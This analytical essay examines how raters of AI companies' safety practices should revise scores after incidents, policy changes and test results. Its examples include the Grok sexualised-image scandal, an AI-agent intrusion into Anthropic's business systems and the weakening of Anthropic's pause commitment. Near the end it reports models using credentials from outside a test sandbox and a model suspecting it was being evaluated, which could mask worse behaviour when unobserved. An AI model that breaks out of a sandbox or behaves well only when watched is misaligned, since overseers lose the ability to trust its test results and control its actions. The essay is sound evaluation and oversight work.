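Even when the written rules stay the same, the people who apply them may become stricter. Researchers score governments' respect for human rights each year from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Taken at face value, those scores show little progress over several decades. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the organisations had been looking harder, in more places, and counting more kinds of conduct as abuse, so a government had to behave better to get the same score.

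To correct for this, he combined the yearly scores with records of particular events, such as genocides and mass killings. Scholars revise these records as facts emerge. His statistical model let the standard behind the yearly scores shift over time but kept the standard behind the event records fixed. In the adjusted scores, respect for human rights has improved since around the 1980s.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed this in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), arguing that the improvement comes mainly from a decline in mass killings and doesn't prove that governments torture or imprison fewer people. The adjusted trend depends heavily on which records a researcher treats as fixed.

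Reviewers of AI companies could become stricter in the same way, because each year they know more about the risks and the models they read about are more capable. The institute gives its panel grading scales with absolute standards, but reviewers can still expect more from "good practice" in 2026 than they did in 2025. The panel could check for this by grading the same invented company in every edition. If that company's grade fell from C to D+, the reviewers' standard would have risen, and the rater could take that into account before reporting that real companies had got worse.

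Raters have good reason to raise the standard deliberately. Safeguards that were adequate for a model that wrote mediocre code may be far too weak for Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company that kept the same safeguards as its models improved would be taking larger risks each year, but its score under a fixed standard would not reflect them.

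In 2005 the car safety programme Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars. When it retested the car in 2017, it gave it none. Fiat had changed the Punto relatively little, but the tests had become harder and competing cars had improved. The new rating was useful to people choosing a new car that year, but it did not mean that the Punto had become more dangerous.

A rater may also want harder questions because the old ones no longer distinguish between companies. All thirteen companies in the 2025 Transparency Index earned the points for publishing a change log and terms of use. Replacing those two indicators with two that no company meets would make the index more informative, but it would lower every score by two points even though nothing had got worse. If the rater did this in every edition, companies could improve steadily while their scores stayed flat.

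SaferAI avoids this for now by setting a very high standard from the start. Even the peer ceiling is only 51%, so companies can improve for years before the questions become too easy. The drawback is that every company looks bad at first, and some readers will dismiss a scale on which the leader gets 34%.

A rater could instead keep the same rule in every edition but make its requirements depend on what the model can do. For example, the rule might require outside verification of safeguards once independent tests show that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. More companies would then have to meet the stricter requirement as their models improved. Outsiders would have to run the tests, since a company could avoid the stricter requirement by testing its own model badly.

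Under such a rule, a company with weaker models could outrank a more careful company with frontier models. That ranking would be right for a regulator who wants to know where safeguards fall short of the danger, but it would mislead a job applicant who wants to know which company takes safety most seriously. A score under a fixed standard would serve the applicant better. A rater with enough staff could publish both scores.

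## Revising a score after an incident

A rater can plan a change of standard months ahead, but incidents usually happen between editions. Many of the facts are still missing when people start asking whether the company deserves its grade. The Future of Life Institute published its Winter 2025 index in December 2025. Later that month, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The institute published its next grade for xAI the following July.

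A rater should write down the procedure before an incident, because during a scandal they may be tempted to work backwards from the grade everyone expects.

### The procedure

1. Establish what is known and what is disputed. "Grok made these images" and "xAI knew that it would" belong in separate entries of the evidence register, because they require different evidence.
2. Decide whose failure it was. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide called Google a "co-creator" of the Character.AI chatbot he had used, since Google had contributed money, staff and technology. Google answered that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. A rater has to take a position on this before counting the case against Google DeepMind, as the index's reviewers did.
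3. Judge severity and scale of use. Severity covers how many people the incident harmed, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Scale of use matters because ten dangerous answers among a billion conversations are weaker evidence of bad safeguards than ten among a thousand.
4. Name the indicators that the incident bears on. Months before a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI only banned the account. If that account is right, the incident bears on how the company reports danger to the authorities, and much less on its benchmark results.
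5. Ask whether the old score already allowed for it. If a company had a low grade because its filters were weak, an incident caused by weak filters is partly old news.
6. Ask whether rivals share the weakness. If they do, the rater should lower their scores as well, or lower nobody's.
7. Score the company's response separately from the harm.
8. Publish the change with the reasons and a date for another look.

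A rater who skips the fifth and sixth steps will usually move the score too far.

### The incident indicator in the AI Safety Index

The summer edition's new indicator on incidents covers publicly reported cases in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm. The Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers to consider the harm, whether the company disclosed it openly, and whether it took corrective action. Because one indicator covers both the harm and the response, a company with a bad incident and an excellent response could look the same as one with a mild incident and a poor response.

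The definition is also applied loosely in practice. The entry for Mistral describes hackers who stole 450 repositories of the company's source code and training data. This was a serious theft from an AI company, not a harm caused by its model.

The indicator probably has little effect on the overall score, because it is one of nine in the current harms dimension, which is one of six dimensions. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, going from a perfect incident record to the worst possible one would lower a company's overall score by 4 ÷ 54, or about 0.07 points. Reviewers can choose their own weights, so a shocking case may count for much more.

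### How far to move the score

The size of the change should depend mainly on how much more likely the incident was under bad safeguards than under good ones. Take the figures from the earlier example on clean records: a 10% chance of an incident with adequate safeguards, 40% with inadequate ones, and a rater who starts out 60% confident that they are adequate. This time the incident happens, and Bayes' rule gives

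(0.6 × 0.10) ÷ (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.06 ÷ 0.22 = 27%

Suppose the dimension should score 3 if the safeguards are adequate and 1 if they aren't. Before the incident, its score was 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2. Afterwards it is 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 1, or about 1.55, which lowers the grade by two letter steps, from a C to a D+. The overall score, which is the average of six dimensions, drops by only 0.11.

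The result changes a lot with the first assumption:

| Chance of the incident with adequate safeguards | With inadequate safeguards | Confidence afterwards | Dimension score | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 7% | 1.14 | −0.18 |
| 10% | 40% | 27% | 1.55 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 40% | 57% | 2.14 | −0.01 |

In the last row, the incident was nearly as likely under good safeguards as under poor ones, so it provides almost no evidence about which kind the company has. This can be true even of a terrible incident. If attackers find a technique that defeats every model on the market, the first company they use it on has been more unlucky than careless.

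The size of the drop also depends on the starting score. If the rater had been only 20% confident in the company's safeguards, the dimension score would have started at 1.4 and fallen to 1.12. A company with a low score loses fewer points, as it should, because the rater already expected trouble.

A publicly known incident should lower a secretive company's score as much as an open company's, if incidents at each company are equally likely to become public whether its safeguards are good or bad. A secretive company's incidents become public less often, so a rater may feel that one known case must stand for many hidden ones. But under this condition, the chance of publicity appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out.

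None of this measures how much harm the incident did. If two companies have the same weak filter, but one has a thousand users and the other has a hundred million, the weakness will do far more damage at the second company. A rater who wants to hold companies accountable for damage needs a separate indicator for it.

Many readers will think that a drop of 0.11 is absurdly small for a serious incident. A cap is one remedy, but the simplest is to announce the change in the dimension first and the overall score second. Even a drop of 0.11 can change a letter grade. It would lower Google DeepMind's score from 2.01 to 1.90, and its grade from a C to a C-.

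### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs to undress the people in them. According to Futurism, the results appeared automatically and publicly on X. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives a total of about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors.

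That is roughly 10,000 an hour. Bloomberg's count for a single day, which the Future of Life Institute cites, was about 6,700 an hour, so two separate estimates agree on the order of magnitude. It is less certain that all the images were non-consensual. The OECD's AI-generated summary describes all 3 million that way, but the newspaper report that the institute quotes says only that they were sexualised.

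xAI's response came in stages:

- On 4 January, X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who upload it. This put the blame on users.
- On 9 January, Grok told users that only paying subscribers could generate images. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International* (2026) notes that subscribers could still undress women in photographs.
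- On 14 January, xAI said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. The block covered all users, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. xAI also promised to block some image generation in places where it is illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.
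- Two days later, the *Guardian* reported that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

Governments acted faster than the company. By 6 January, Fortune (2026) had reported demands from Britain and a denunciation by the European Commission. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

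Most of the procedure is easy to apply here. Users made the requests, but xAI built the tool, ran it and published the output. The fact that xAI later blocked such requests suggests it could have refused them from the start. The harm was severe and very widespread. The institute's incident entries for the other eight companies contain nothing similar, so there is little reason to lower their scores. A company with adequate safeguards would be unlikely to let this go on for more than two weeks, so the top row of the table fits better than the middle one. xAI's response deserves a separate low score because the early measures were partial and the last one had an obvious gap.

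The fifth step is less straightforward because the old grade already accounted for much of this problem. xAI had an F for current harms in the winter edition, partly because of what the Future of Life Institute called exceptionally poor results on a Stanford benchmark. That benchmark tests, among other things, whether a model refuses requests involving child sexual abuse material.

### Why xAI fell from a D to an F

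xAI's overall score dropped from 1.17 in Winter 2025 to 0.65 in Summer 2026. It would be natural to blame the scandal. The dimension grades show that most of the fall happened elsewhere. The winter edition gives exact dimension scores and the summer edition only letters, so the table shows the range that each letter allows:

| Dimension | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.18 (D) | D- (0.70 to 0.99) | −0.19 to −0.48 |
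| Current harms | 0.57 (F) | F (0 to 0.69) | +0.12 to −0.57 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 (D+) | D (1.00 to 1.29) | −0.21 to −0.50 |
| Existential safety | 0.40 (F) | F (0 to 0.69) | +0.29 to −0.40 |
| Governance | 1.20 (D) | F (0 to 0.69) | −0.51 to −1.20 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 (C) | D (1.00 to 1.29) | −0.91 to −1.20 |
| Overall | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |

The incident and military indicators both belong to the current harms dimension. Even if xAI's score on that dimension had fallen to zero, that would account for less than 0.10 (0.57 ÷ 6) of the 0.52-point fall. More than four-fifths of the fall comes from the other five dimensions, and the published comments on those dimensions don't mention the images.

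Governance and information sharing lost the most. xAI's missing survey is an obvious suspect, because in the winter survey the company had described who oversees whistleblowing, how independent the investigations are and how it protects people who complain. The summer reviewers had no new answers. But a comparison with the three Chinese companies, which also had low scores, makes the survey look less important:

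| | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the winter survey | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Returned the summer survey | No | No | Yes | No |
| Governance | D to F | D to F | D to F | D+ to D- |
| Information sharing | C to D | C- to D- | C- to D | D+ to D |
| Change in overall score | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.24 | −0.11 |

Z.ai answered both surveys and still fell from a D to an F for governance. DeepSeek answered neither and had no scandal on the scale of Grok's, yet its overall score fell slightly more than xAI's. Something seems to have lowered the whole group's grades. It may have been stricter grading, since two of the panel's eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left and a new one joined.

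The three Chinese companies lost 0.30 on average. If xAI had lost the same amount for the same reasons, about 0.22 of its loss would be left to attribute to factors specific to xAI: the scandal, the missing survey, its military work and any other change in its practices. This is a rough estimate, since the three companies differ from xAI in many ways. With DeepSeek alone as the comparison, none of xAI's loss would be left to explain.

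The scandal may also have done more damage than the table shows, because xAI's grade for current harms might otherwise have gone up. By May 2026 its newer model matched Google DeepMind's on three of the index's four sets of safety benchmarks and beat it on the fourth, and Google DeepMind got a C for current harms. If xAI had got the same C, at 2.0, its overall score would have been between about 0.87 and 0.98, which is a D- and still well below its winter score. So the scandal may have lowered xAI's overall grade from a D- to an F, but xAI would very likely have lost its D anyway.

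Reviewers gave a single grade for the dimension, so no one can separate the incident indicator from the military one using these data. The institute's summary describes xAI's military work with the phrase "without ideological constraints", which its evidence sheet attributes to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

A rater could avoid most of this inference by asking reviewers for two grades, one that counts the incident and one as if it hadn't happened. The difference would be their estimate of the incident's effect, and the second grade would take each reviewer a minute.

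### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

The Grok images were public, so few people disputed that they existed. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems, and here the two sides disagree about a good deal. The account in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*, sets out both versions:

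| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours to find a way in | Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What the agents reached | Meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of the sales, HR and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic account records |
| How Cathedral behaved | Kept its access to the absolute minimum | Broke some rules of the bug bounty programme and didn't fully disclose what it had done |
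| What it means | A serious gap in the defence of vital American technology | Cathedral exaggerates the significance for national security |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that the agents got in through flaws in another supplier's business software and reached internal data. "Under 12 hours" and "days" can both be true if the two sides measured from different starting points.

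Anthropic also says that the intruders didn't reach customers' conversations, the code of its AI systems or its model weights. The Slack messages aren't on that list, as 凤凰网 reports it, and they could contain valuable information about unreleased models, so a rater should ask about them.

Both sides have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, so finding a flaw at a well-known company is good advertising. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) points out Cathedral's ties to DOGE, the US government efficiency office where its founders had worked. These ties belong in the register, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the claim. The best outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought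 that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He also thought that the risk from connected outside software is common and hard to deal with.

The supplier and Anthropic share responsibility, because the supplier wrote the faulty software and Anthropic chose to connect it to sensitive data. On the evidence so far, the harm is slight, since Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

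The AI Safety Index doesn't score how well companies protect their own systems, and its incident indicator covers harm from AI products, so under a strict reading the intrusion at Anthropic doesn't count. But the summer edition counted Mistral's stolen code and DeepSeek's open database, so leaving out the intrusion would favour Anthropic. If the index includes it, Anthropic compares fairly well with the other two companies. The DeepSeek leak exposed users' conversations and the Mistral theft took source code, and Anthropic says it lost neither.

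Anthropic's rivals probably share the weakness, since other companies use the same software and Stamos regards the problem as general. A large deduction would also punish Anthropic for making itself easier to test. Its bug bounty programme invites outsiders to look for security flaws, and the institute found no public programme of that kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Anthropic's response seems good, if its account is accurate. The company says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also told federal officials and kept the software switched off until the supplier had confirmed a fix.

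These facts roughly match the bottom row of the calculation, which changes the overall score by about 0.01. A rater could reasonably leave the score alone, mark Anthropic's security as under review, and list what would change the result: evidence that the agents reached research secrets, a fuller report from Cathedral, or an independent investigation. A review ninety days after the first reports would fall in late January 2027.

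### Waiting, revising at once, or marking a score as under review

The simplest policy is to wait for the next edition. This treats developers equally by keeping a common cut-off date, and it allows time to establish the facts. However, the published grade may be wrong for months. Anyone who looked up xAI in March 2026 found a D and no mention of the images.

Revising the score immediately keeps it current but gives up that equal treatment, and early reports are often wrong. If the rater lowers a score and has to raise it again three weeks later, both changes look careless.

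Credit rating agencies have dealt with this trade-off for decades. They revise ratings whenever they think it necessary, but they also publish warnings that a rating may change. S&P puts a borrower on "CreditWatch" when it sees at least a one-in-two chance of a rating change, usually within 90 days. Moody's places ratings "under review" in much the same way. The old rating stays in force until the agency decides.

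Credit rating agencies deliberately change ratings slowly. Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken, in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), found that agencies change a rating only when it is some distance from what the borrower's finances imply, and then make only part of the adjustment. In later work they estimated that this approach delays rating changes by more than half a year on average. Richard Cantor and Christopher Mann of Moody's found that ratings inferred from bond prices predicted near-term defaults better than the agency's own ratings, but changed far more often and frequently changed back.

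Revising a score too slowly can leave it badly wrong. The major credit rating agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

Credit agencies also have a reason for stability that AI raters lack. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating, so a downgrade can force them to sell and then to buy again if the agency reverses it. Lowering Anthropic's score from a C+ to a C doesn't force anyone to sell, so AI raters can revise their scores somewhat faster.

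The label seems the best choice for most incidents. It tells readers promptly that something has happened without pretending that the rater already knows what it means. To be useful it needs a few rules:

- The rater applies it only when a plausible finding would move a dimension by at least one letter step. Otherwise every large company would be under review all the time.
- It states the question, for example "whether xAI's image filters work in the separate app".
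- It names the dimension, and leaves the others unmarked.
- It ends on a stated date. If the facts are still unclear then, the rater says so and either renews it or removes it.

Revising a score at once makes sense when the main facts are beyond dispute and the change would be large. When xAI announced its block on 14 January 2026, a rater could already have lowered the company's incident record score with little risk of having to reverse it. A rater can wait if an incident would move the overall score by only 0.01.

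### How controversy scores take points away and give them back

Companies that rate firms on environmental and social conduct publish separate "controversy" scores, which fall after bad news and recover later. LSEG, which now owns the Refinitiv ratings, counts a company's controversies on 23 topics in each financial year and compares the company with others in its industry. A company with no controversies gets the highest score. LSEG then combines this score with its main ESG score, so a poor controversy record lowers the combined score.

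Large companies get more press coverage, so LSEG gives each of their controversies less weight. A controversy at one of the largest firms counts about a third as much as one at a small firm, and a controversy at a medium firm about two-thirds as much. The correction is crude, but AI raters have the same problem and most don't correct for it.

Over time, a company regains the points it lost for a controversy, without having to show that it has fixed anything. The controversy counts in the year it occurs and can count again the next year if there are new developments, such as a lawsuit or a fine. Otherwise it drops out of the score. But a company that has fixed the fault may keep losing points because a court case is slow.

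MSCI scores each case from 0 to 10. Its analysts judge how serious the harm was, how far it spread, whether the company was directly responsible, and whether the case is still going on. A very severe case that is direct and ongoing gets a 0 and a red flag. The score improves as the company settles or resolves the case. The worst case determines the company's score, so ten small incidents don't add up to a large one. This prevents much double counting, but it can also hide that a company fails in small ways every month.

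MSCI's questions would clearly distinguish the two AI cases. The Grok images were severe, widespread and directly xAI's responsibility, and the *Guardian*'s test of the app suggests that the case was still open after the announced fix. The Anthropic intrusion came through a supplier, did little harm as far as is known, and seems to be mostly closed.

Whether an AI developer regains points should depend on a tested repair, and raters can use the same arithmetic to raise the score. Suppose the company from the earlier example, now at 27%, repairs its safeguards and outsiders test them. A company with adequate safeguards would pass such a test 90% of the time, and one with inadequate safeguards would pass 30% of the time. If this company passes, confidence that its safeguards are adequate rises to 53% and the dimension score rises to 2.06, most of the way back to 2.2. A second independent pass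 would raise the score above 2.2.

### Publicity and double counting

An incident with vivid pictures or a famous victim gets more attention than a duller one that did the same harm. In hindsight, people also tend to think that any competent company would have prevented the incident, so they set the "adequate safeguards" figure too low and move the score too far. The best protection is to estimate the chances for broad classes of incident in advance, such as "intruder reaches business data through a supplier", and to use those figures whoever the victim is. A rater can also ask what the score would be if the same facts had appeared in a footnote to a system card.

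*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) and *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) are news articles that repeat Cathedral's claim. They are useful for checking details, but they add almost no evidence beyond Cathedral's own report. If a rater in the earlier example mistook a second article for a second incident, confidence in the company's safeguards would fall from 27% to 9%.

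One event can also lower scores on several dimensions. The Grok images could count under incidents and under government notifications in information sharing, and an angry reviewer might also count them under governance. Lowering several scores is sometimes right. If the scandal had revealed that xAI's managers overruled a safety team, that would be new evidence about governance, but the images alone are not. For each dimension, the rater should write down which new fact justifies the change, and leave the score unchanged if there isn't one.

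### Lawsuits without a verdict

A rater doesn't always need to wait for a court to rule, because the facts may not depend on the legal question. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over deepfakes of her, and Futurism reports that xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken the platform's terms. The court may take years to decide who is liable, but neither side's legal argument changes the fact that Grok produced millions of sexualised images.

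*Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says that French police and Europol searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. The search shows that the authorities took the matter seriously, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

When the facts are in dispute, it is probably better to keep the current score, mark it as under review, and print the possible scores next to it. Suppose a lawsuit claims that a company removed a safeguard, and the rater thinks there is an even chance that this is true. The dimension score should fall from 2.2 to 1.55 if the claim is true and stay at 2.2 if it is false. The rater could give the allegation partial weight and publish the average, 1.875, but that would mean changing the score now and almost certainly again after the trial.

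Settlements often end a case without establishing whether the allegations are true. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit and four others in 2026. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial about a child's death would be painful and expensive even if it won. The rater should record the settlement, look for any accompanying change to the product, and leave the allegation marked as unproven.

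## Revising a score after a policy change, a new test result or an insider's account

AI developers often make news without an incident, as when a company rewrites its safety framework, publishes a new test result, or loses an employee who then criticises it in public. A rater can check a rewritten policy line by line, but has to take much of a company's own testing on trust and may be unable to verify what a former employee says.

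### Comparing two versions of a policy

When a company revises its framework, the rater should compare the old and new texts and rescore only the indicators that the changes affect. A rater who rescores everything may also judge unchanged passages differently, which would move the score for reasons unrelated to the revision.

Stelling and colleagues did this for xAI and Google DeepMind. These are some of the changes they found between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework:

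| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists what the company will draw on, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| Safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Gives an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | Compares progress with "historical rates" |
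| Competitors | No provision | Lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models |
| Oversight | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

The first two changes lowered the same indicator, and all the changes together lowered only 4 of the 65 indicators. By contrast, when xAI dropped one promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, three indicators fell. That is fair if the promise had earned credit on all three.

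The study's tables of changes list only losses, but a rater should look just as hard for gains. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models.

### Telling adaptation from weakening

A company may remove a promise because it turned out to be badly designed or because keeping it had become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell which without a change log that gives reasons.

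The timing of a policy change can help a rater judge why it was made. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework in August no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a rater should ask for the reason and publish the answer.

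A good explanation for withdrawing a promise shouldn't restore the lost points, because outsiders can no longer hold the company to that promise. The rater can credit the explanation under openness instead.

### Anthropic's 2024 revision

In October 2024 Anthropic published a second version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "more flexible and nuanced". SaferAI responded with *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* (2024), which lowered the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because vaguer descriptions had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards.

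In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks. That could be an adaptation, though such an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed test. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had made its teams prioritize frequency.

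The longer interval would hardly affect Anthropic's score under SaferAI's current rubric. Anthropic still scores 100% on that indicator because the checklist doesn't require the schedule to be frequent. A rater comparing two versions should therefore also record changes that the rubric can't score.

### Version 3 and the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the 2024 version, the company had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

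Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies.

Anthropic (2026) says it made the change mainly because less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. It also says its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It also thinks a single company may be unable to meet the strictest security standards.

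In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in detail and point out that a footnote to the old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, makes a similar point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the policy had given an impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

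A rater could summarise the main changes like this:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fall short | Only in the two situations above | Weaker |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A standard for Anthropic's own future models | A recommendation to the whole industry | Weaker |
| Automated AI research | A safety argument is due once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is higher, and Anthropic no longer promises the argument | Weaker |
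| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required | Same |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Adds an overall risk assessment every three to six months, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| Staff reports of violations | Go to the officer in charge of the policy | Staff can also choose an executive who doesn't report to that officer | Stronger |

Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to see the update more favourably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow, and they value the new risk reports. They still worry, among other things, that the reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account and that other companies will drop promises without adding anything in return.

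Anthropic explained some of its policy changes but not its removal of radiological and nuclear risks, so a rater has less basis for treating the removal as an adaptation.

### How the raters scored version 3

The 34% that Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic is for version 2.2 of its safety policy and does not apply to version 3. Under their rubric, version 3 would probably score lower. An average indicator carries about 1.5% of the overall score, so falling from 50% to zero on one would lower the total by about 0.8 points, and two such drops would be enough to put OpenAI first. The improvements in version 3 would add less, because version 2.2 already scored 90% for letting staff raise concerns and 75% for publishing risk assessments.

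Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index rose from a C+ in the winter edition to a B- in the summer edition, the highest of the nine companies. Yet one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it.

These judgements can be consistent because the panel grades the whole dimension. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised its risk tiers and outside reviews. They also had the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. It defines large-scale harm in numbers, for example as more than 50 deaths in one incident. SaferAI scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

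Readers can't tell how much the weaker pause commitment lowered Anthropic's score. The institute could give reviewers the old and new texts with the changes marked, and ask them to grade both.

Anyone revising a score should also check which version of the policy was graded. The grading sheets list version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, from 29 April. Version 3.3, which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, took effect on 26 May, eight days before the evidence cut-off. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, the day after the index came out. "Anthropic's framework: B-" could therefore refer to several texts, and "version 3.2: B-" would be clearer.

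Promises that depend on competitors complicate the rule of rescoring only what changed. If a competitor drops its safeguards, Anthropic may no longer have to delay a model, even though its own policy has not changed. The rater should mark such promises in the evidence register and recheck them whenever a major competitor changes its practices.

### Good news from a company's own tests

In November 2026 Anthropic published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

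The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance if Anthropic ran even a few dozen scenarios. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means almost nothing, since detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 scenarios per model. Mythos 5.2 is a big improvement on Mythos 5 but about level with Opus 5.5, so a rater who had based the old score on Opus 5.5 would have little reason to change it.

A bigger problem is that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

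If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its average result hides how it behaves the rest of the time. In the worst case, every violation comes from scenarios where it suspected nothing:

| Share of scenarios where the model suspects a test | Violations in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic. The 96% comes from a different test, and considering that something might be a test is not the same as believing it or acting on it. Anthropic could narrow the range a lot by publishing separate violation rates for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion.

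The rater also has to consider that Anthropic designed the test, ran it and benefits from the result. But Anthropic also published the poor 39% result for Mythos 5, which makes the good results it reports more believable.

Still, a pass on a company's own test should raise a score less than a pass on an outsider's. In the earlier example, passing an outside test raised confidence that a company's safeguards were adequate from 27% to 53%. If companies with adequate safeguards pass their own tests 95% of the time and those with inadequate ones pass 70% of the time, passing the company's own test raises that confidence only to 33%.

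A rater could reasonably give Anthropic full credit under risk assessment for running and publishing the test, and partial credit for the result until an outsider repeats it. The UK institute has already tested a pre-release version, so outside access is possible.

### What a former employee can tell a rater

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

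A rater should first ask what each person could have seen. Coxon's job gave first-hand knowledge of Anthropic, but not of OpenAI. Robinson's access is unusually valuable because so much of OpenAI's grade rests on documents like the ones Robinson's team wrote, and few other people could say whether those documents were truthful.

But a "broken" culture could mean many things, and such a general remark mainly affects the indicator for reporting culture. If Robinson said that managers had removed a particular result from a particular report, the rater should review every indicator that relies on that report. The account of OpenAI employees flagging the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations describes a specific decision that a rater can investigate.

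Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast about AI, and no indicator measures such forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about whether their employer handles it well. Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is more relevant to the index's existential safety dimension, where Anthropic already has a D+.

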